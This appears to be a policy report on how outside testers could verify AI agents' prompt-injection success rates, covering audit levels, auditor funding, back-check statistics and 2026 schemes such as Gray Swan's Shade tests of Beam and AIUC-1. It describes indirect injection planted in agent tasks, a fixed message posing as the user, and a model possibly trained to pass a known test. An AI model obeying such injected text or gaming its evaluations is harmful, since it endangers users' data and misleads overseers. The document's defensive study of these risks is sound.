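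The verifier also has to identify the exact model, standing instructions, tools, filters and settings under test, and check that customers get the same ones. A provider could, without intending to mislead, submit an agent with the confirmation box on when half its customers have turned it off. The verifier could check for such differences by opening ordinary customer accounts under another name and running some of the trials there. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models. This might expose a swapped model, but they note little research on whether such methods can detect changed instructions or filters.

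### Access, records and the right to publish

The access a verifier needs depends on the claim. To measure how often the product leaks a file, a tester needs a customer's access, generous usage limits and a record of the agent's tool calls. To check how well the model itself resists attacks, the tester must also be able to switch off the outer filters, because those filters can hide a weak model, as they did in SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields do.

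The verifier should keep the raw logs of every trial, including the ones that crashed, so that a second judge can rescore them. Without these logs, readers have to trust the first judge. With Dreadnode's logs, for example, an outsider could check how many of its reported findings were actually refusals.

Testers make mistakes, and a false alarm can harm a provider, so the provider should see a draft and be able to correct factual errors, such as a wrong version number or a tool that the verifier set up badly. It should not be able to stop publication, and the contract can set the publication date in advance. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the company's objections alongside the auditors' replies. If an attack still works on the publication date, the verifier can publish the success rate but withhold the attack's text.

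The result should then expire when the model, instructions, tools or permissions change, since it describes an agent that customers no longer have.

### Four levels of assurance

Few verifiers could fully meet all these requirements, so readers need to know to what extent a given audit met them. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading AI companies. The costs are their own rough estimates.

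| Level | Length and access | What auditors still can't rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months; internal logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
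| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes how sure the auditors are, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could find that a company's safeguards are poor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would assume the other might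 cheat.

A level 1 auditor could attack the office agent 1,000 times and publish the result, but would largely take the provider's word for how it ran its earlier tests. If the provider had run five suites and published only the best result, only a level 2 audit would be likely to uncover this, by rerunning some of the internal tests and interviewing the people who ran them. Small businesses that read a provider's announcements need protection from this kind of selection, so level 1 seems too low for checking a published rate unless the auditor measures a new one.

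### Who pays the verifier

Brundage and colleagues set out rules to keep auditors independent. A lead auditor may not directly own shares in the audited company, and everyone else on the audit must disclose any they hold. Auditing firms should keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but auditors who specialise in frontier AI may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier AI companies. People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period. Because experts are scarce, a recent employee might still help with a narrow technical task.

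An auditor's pay must not depend on its findings, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still hope to be hired again next year. At level 3, the money must come from someone other than the audited company. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources: insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, or business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

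Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a good reason to want accurate results. They may be less troubled by a result that overstates the risk and justifies a higher premium. A levy is closest to Gujarat's central pool, but if the companies that pay it also run the body that spends it, they could still favour lenient testers. Whoever holds the money should also assign the auditor, preferably at random from a qualified list.

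Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The body might ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat an audit, much as the engineering colleges repeated audits in Gujarat.

### A back-check of a 0.5% claim

Suppose the provider claims that attacks on the office agent succeed 0.5% of the time. The provider and the verifier agree on the kinds of scenario this claim covers, and the verifier privately writes a large pool of such scenarios. For each of 1,000 trials, the verifier draws a scenario at random and runs it in a fresh copy of the office. If 11 or more attacks succeed, the verifier rejects the claim.

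If the claim is true, about five attacks should succeed. The chance of 11 or more is:

1 − Σ C(1000, k) × 0.005^k × 0.995^(1000 − k) ≈ 1.3%, with k running from 0 to 10

C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 1,000 attacks succeed. The same formula gives the chance of rejection for other true rates:

| True success rate | Chance that the verifier rejects the claim |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% |
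| 1% | 42% |
| 1.5% | 88% |
| 2% | 99% |

The test will therefore rarely reject a true claim, and it will fail to detect an actual rate of 2% only about 1% of the time. A much smaller test couldn't keep both errors this rare. With 100 trials and a threshold of three successes, the risk of rejecting a true claim would be about the same, but the verifier would fail to detect a 2% rate about 68% of the time.

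Even with 1,000 trials, a provider whose real rate is 1%, twice what it claims, has a 58% chance of passing. To catch it reliably, the verifier would need roughly 6,000 trials. The verifier must also refuse retests after a rejection, because this provider would have a 93% chance of passing at least once if it were allowed up to three 1,000-trial tests.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose one scenario in 200 always works and the others never do, so that the 0.5% claim is true. A verifier who writes 50 scenarios and runs each 20 times has a 22% chance of including one that always works. That one scenario would produce 20 successes, and the verifier would wrongly reject the claim. If one scenario in 50 always works, the true rate is 2%, and the verifier has a 36% chance of including none of them and seeing no successes.

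The judge has to be very accurate too. If it catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures, the verifier will reject a true 0.5% claim about 85% of the time. Searching for the unique code is safer. A person should still read every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures. If the claim is close to true, there should be only a dozen or so apparent successes.

A claim that passes the test may still be wrong. Ten successes would be one too few to reject the claim but would point to a rate of about 1%, so the verifier should publish the count as well as the verdict. The count applies only to the kinds of scenario agreed on.

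### Cost, leaks, scarce testers and delay

The price is high for a single customer but much lower per customer when many share it. If 20,000 firms rent the office agent, a level 1 audit would cost $15 to $30 per firm. Repeating it after every monthly release would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year, which a large provider could afford and a start-up probably couldn't. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small companies might give up on a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit. A provider could limit the expense by paying for full audits after major changes and cheaper back-checks in between, and only the largest providers could be required to do both.

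Leaks are a more serious worry. A verifier that works for several providers will hold attacks that still succeed, many of them against more than one company's agents, which makes it a good target for thieves. It can reduce the risk by working on the provider's premises or on monitored computers, and by dividing sensitive material among different people. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets each side keep its material hidden from the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. These measures don't eliminate the risk, but the remaining risk is no reason to withhold the success rate.

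The shortage of testers may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms to choose from in the first year of its experiment, but random assignment means little if only three firms can test the office agent properly and two of them already work for its provider. The European Commission allows for a similar shortage in banking. A financial firm that can show that no fully qualified tester is available may use a less qualified one, provided it deals with the extra risks and the authority assesses the tester. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, many of whom have the technical skills. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small firm may turn down the riskiest systems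 if an unwelcome finding could bring a lawsuit from a much larger company.

An audit that takes two months will always lag behind an agent that changes every week. Random back-checks help, because a provider that can't tell which claims will be checked has to be careful with all of them. Suppose each published rate has a 20% chance of a back-check, as each reading did in Gujarat. A provider that misstates ten rates would escape every check only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). Back-checks work only if being caught has consequences for the provider, such as a published correction or a lost contract. They also don't protect a firm whose agent is attacked in the first days after an update, before any verifier has looked at the new version.

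## Outside checks available in 2026

The small firm can't order a random back-check of its office agent. None of the main schemes in 2026 assigns testers at random or pays them from a shared fund, and developers mostly decide for themselves whether to allow outside testing. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, supports that arrangement. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" as a supplement to the developer's own. Philanthropists have paid for some independent assessments, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which calls that money unpredictable and proposes that developers pay into a shared fund.

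### Gray Swan's tests of Beam

Most buyers will see outside testing as a few pages in a developer's own report. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes tests that Reflection commissioned from Gray Swan, the company that runs the injection competitions. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and Reflection published the results.

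Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker trained partly on techniques from those competitions. Shade tries each scenario up to 200 times. To test indirect injection, Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents doing real coding and personal tasks. In each record, it picked a place where any outsider could plant text of any length, and a harmful goal that the agent could achieve in one turn. It then replayed the task on Beam from that point, with Shade's injection in place.

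Single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. Reflection's own injection tests look far more reassuring, but they used one fixed message, which posed as the user and asked the agent to carry out the attacker's goal first. The message succeeded in 3.1% of 949 attempts on one benchmark and 3.6% of 560 on another. After Reflection added a short instruction telling Beam to ignore commands found in emails, files and web pages, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero.

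Reflection warns that the zero doesn't mean it has solved the problem, since a fixed message can't show how Beam copes with an attacker who adapts. Even for that one message, the true success rate could still be about 0.5% after no successes in 560 attempts. The two sets of results also describe different systems. Gray Swan ran Beam in its own harness or in OpenClaw, another agent harness, whereas the protective instruction comes with Reflection's harness, Mirror. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no result for Shade against Beam in Mirror with the instruction switched on, the setup many of Reflection's customers would be using.

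Gray Swan had trained its injection attacker against Claude models, so an attacker built for Beam might do better. The testing also ran throughout Beam's development, which gave Reflection time to fix what Gray Swan found. But unless Gray Swan kept some scenarios back for the end, Beam may have been trained to pass this particular test. Reflection doesn't say whether Gray Swan kept any back.

Some of the other results rest on very few trials. In another Gray Swan benchmark, Beam never obeyed an instruction to leak data when the instruction was hidden in a page of documentation, but it was tested on only five such episodes. A model that obeyed 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all five.

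To Reflection's credit, it published the bad result from Shade, along with a table in which five rival open-weight models resisted the fixed message better than Beam on both benchmarks. Anyone can download Beam, so a sceptic can attack it without permission, which isn't possible with most of the leading commercial models.

### Competitions, bounties and the law on uninvited testing

Gray Swan now runs its indirect-injection competition regularly, with a round in late 2025 and five more by August 2026. The rounds follow a calendar, so a model released the day after one closes can't be tested in the competition until the next.

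Beam is also a target in a three-week public bug bounty that Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. Participants win prizes for indirect injections against the agent harnesses that customers use. This makes the bounty a more realistic test than the earlier competitions, in which the models worked on simulated tasks. But readers can't calculate a success rate from the winning attacks unless Gray Swan also publishes the number of failed attempts.

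People who find flaws outside such events take a legal risk. Companies with bounty programmes usually promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, but the company writes those rules and may dispute whether a researcher followed them, as Anthropic did with Cathedral. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing the account used for the test.

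In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed legal protection, known as a "safe harbour", for auditors and for good-faith researchers who follow established practice. The protection would be narrow enough that people harmed by a careless test could still claim compensation.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is the check closest to what the small firm needs. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched this standard for AI agents in 2025, and it covers prompt injection, unauthorised tool use, privacy, harmful output and other risks. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the standard's text and describes how certification works. Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the applicant's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, then reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

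A company seeking the AIUC-1 certificate first chooses an auditor and fills in a questionnaire that determines which controls apply to its agent. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes the remaining steps in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) and says they typically take four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and works with the company to close them. It then attacks the agent in production to test for prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, after which the auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited, says the auditor reviews production code, settings and logs, and the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts.

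Many certificates for software companies depend largely on documents, so an attack on the live agent is an advance. It could reveal, for instance, that the product lacks a confirmation box described in the provider's policy.

The certificate lasts twelve months, but CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds that it stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. Between those tests, the certified company must test any change it has classed as needing formal approval. If the office agent got a new model every month and AIUC kept to the minimum, outsiders would test only one version in three. The published text of AIUC-1 ties outside tests to the calendar, but in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends a stricter rule for banks, under which a change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions would trigger a fresh assessment of whatever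 the change affects.

An AIUC-1 certificate reveals little about how the agent did. The standard calls for companies to restrict access to their adversarial test records. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. A bank could probably insist on this, but a small firm renting a standard product may get no answer.

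Zeltser is more worried about incentives. A company seeking certification picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Like TinyFish, Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed.

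That is a fair point, and it is more than most testers can offer. But its strength depends on how much of a loss AIUC would bear, and a startup that wants its standard to spread also has a reason to let early customers pass. Another problem is that AIUC helps companies prepare for the tests it then runs, although Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, advise keeping audits and consulting separate. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, but it doesn't run the attacks.

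AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that certificates can't show whether a customer has configured an agent safely, and that relying on a few testers or methods could give many buyers false confidence at the same time.

### Rules for choosing and running a test

A firm that hires its own tester can use *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a buyer's guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. The guide does not certify providers. It covers simple chatbots separately from agents that use tools.

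Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists some warning signs. Weak suppliers pass off a stock collection of jailbreaks as their own work, promise complete coverage or one-click testing, or check only what a model writes and ignore the tools it calls. A tester who ignores tool calls could read the office agent's summary and miss the email containing the bank details. Good suppliers write tests for the customer's system, can reproduce their results, and have a person verify serious findings. They also keep logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step, and let customers rerun old attacks whenever the software changes.

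OWASP also tells buyers to distrust scores when the supplier won't explain how it calculated them. Buyers could reasonably apply that advice to Dreadnode's undefined 85% success rate. The OWASP guide is less helpful on conflicts of interest.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and openness in outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems. The conditions matter because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, the access a developer grants shapes the whole method. Shared minimum terms should also make it harder for a developer to play testers off against each other. But AEF-1 doesn't require developers to invite testers, and it doesn't provide attacks for testers to run.

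### Government institutes

Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, and they can choose their own tests. The US government's CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, have studied agent hijacking together. In an experiment that CAISI described in January 2025, the strongest existing attack on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time, while the strongest of the institutes' new attacks worked 81% of the time. The experiment shows what a second tester with new attacks can add, although the model is long obsolete.

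In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running the American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because the models were free to download. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win, so it was not entirely disinterested, but it published its methods along with the rates.

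With closed models, the institutes depend more on developers' cooperation. They also have to decide what to publish. UK AISI summarises a proposal from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold details, such as working jailbreaks, that could help attackers or leak into training data.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has also started a programme of standardised evaluations on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers couldn't train on the hidden data, but the programme tests AI models, and a model's score wouldn't show whether an agent built on it would leak a file.

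### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly concern disasters. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the strongest provisions on outside testing. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models promise to have qualified independent evaluators test them, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for evaluators and found none. The code mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation, rather than smaller incidents such as the theft of a small firm's customer file.

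California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside assessors for catastrophic risks and to summarise, in their report on each new frontier model, how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it also leaves out most attacks on agents.

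Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer to covering prompt injection, because it requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses and change how they behave. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues that paperwork alone can't satisfy this duty. Synack sells security testing, but the argument seems right. However, the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and an assistant that summarises a firm's mail would not normally count as high-risk.

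Governments have been cautious about requiring red-teaming, even for their own systems. Australia's *Statement 28* requires agencies to test an AI system's safety measures with incorrect or harmful inputs, but says only that they "should" attack it with a red team. The clearest legal duty to hire outside attackers is still the EU's rule for important financial firms. That rule could cover an agent that runs inside a bank's critical systems, but not the same agent at the small firm.

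### Cisco Talos's proposal

On 1 December 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, proposed that outside testing should also become continuous. In *The times, they are a-changing*, Liles (2026) argues that AI agents have made attacks easier to develop and left defenders less time to respond. Liles therefore proposes that independent testers check how well products work in realistic customer environments, whether repairs hold, and how quickly defences contain an attack. The proposal also calls for adaptive tests and reproducible evidence.

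The continuous testing would cover security products, such as those Cisco sells, rather than AI agents in general. Cisco would gain if the testing made customers more willing to buy security products, although its own products would have to undergo the tests too. Much of the idea would carry over to the office agent. For example, an outside tester could rerun the accountant's note, with new variants, after every release. Liles acknowledges that researchers still need to establish what works and what it would cost to continue the testing.

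### How the schemes compare

OWASP's guide, AEF-1 and the laws set terms for testing but don't produce test results. The five schemes below attack agents or the models that run them, but none fully meets all five conditions. "Not stated" means the published descriptions don't give the information.

| Scheme | Tester chosen by someone other than the tested company | Held-out tests | Production version tested | Repeated after changes | Full results published |
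|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade tests of Beam | No | Not stated | No; other harnesses | During development; later, not stated | No; summary only |
| Gray Swan's competitions | Partly; developers sponsor, the public attacks | Yes; new attacks | No; simulated tasks | By calendar | No; full data to two government institutes |
| Gray Swan's bug bounty | Partly; developers sponsor, the public attacks | Yes; new attacks | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
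| AIUC-1 | No; company hires AIUC and picks the auditor | Not stated | Yes | Outside tests every three months; internal tests after changes | No |
| CAISI's test of DeepSeek | Yes | Not stated | No; downloaded models | Not stated | Partly; rates and methods |
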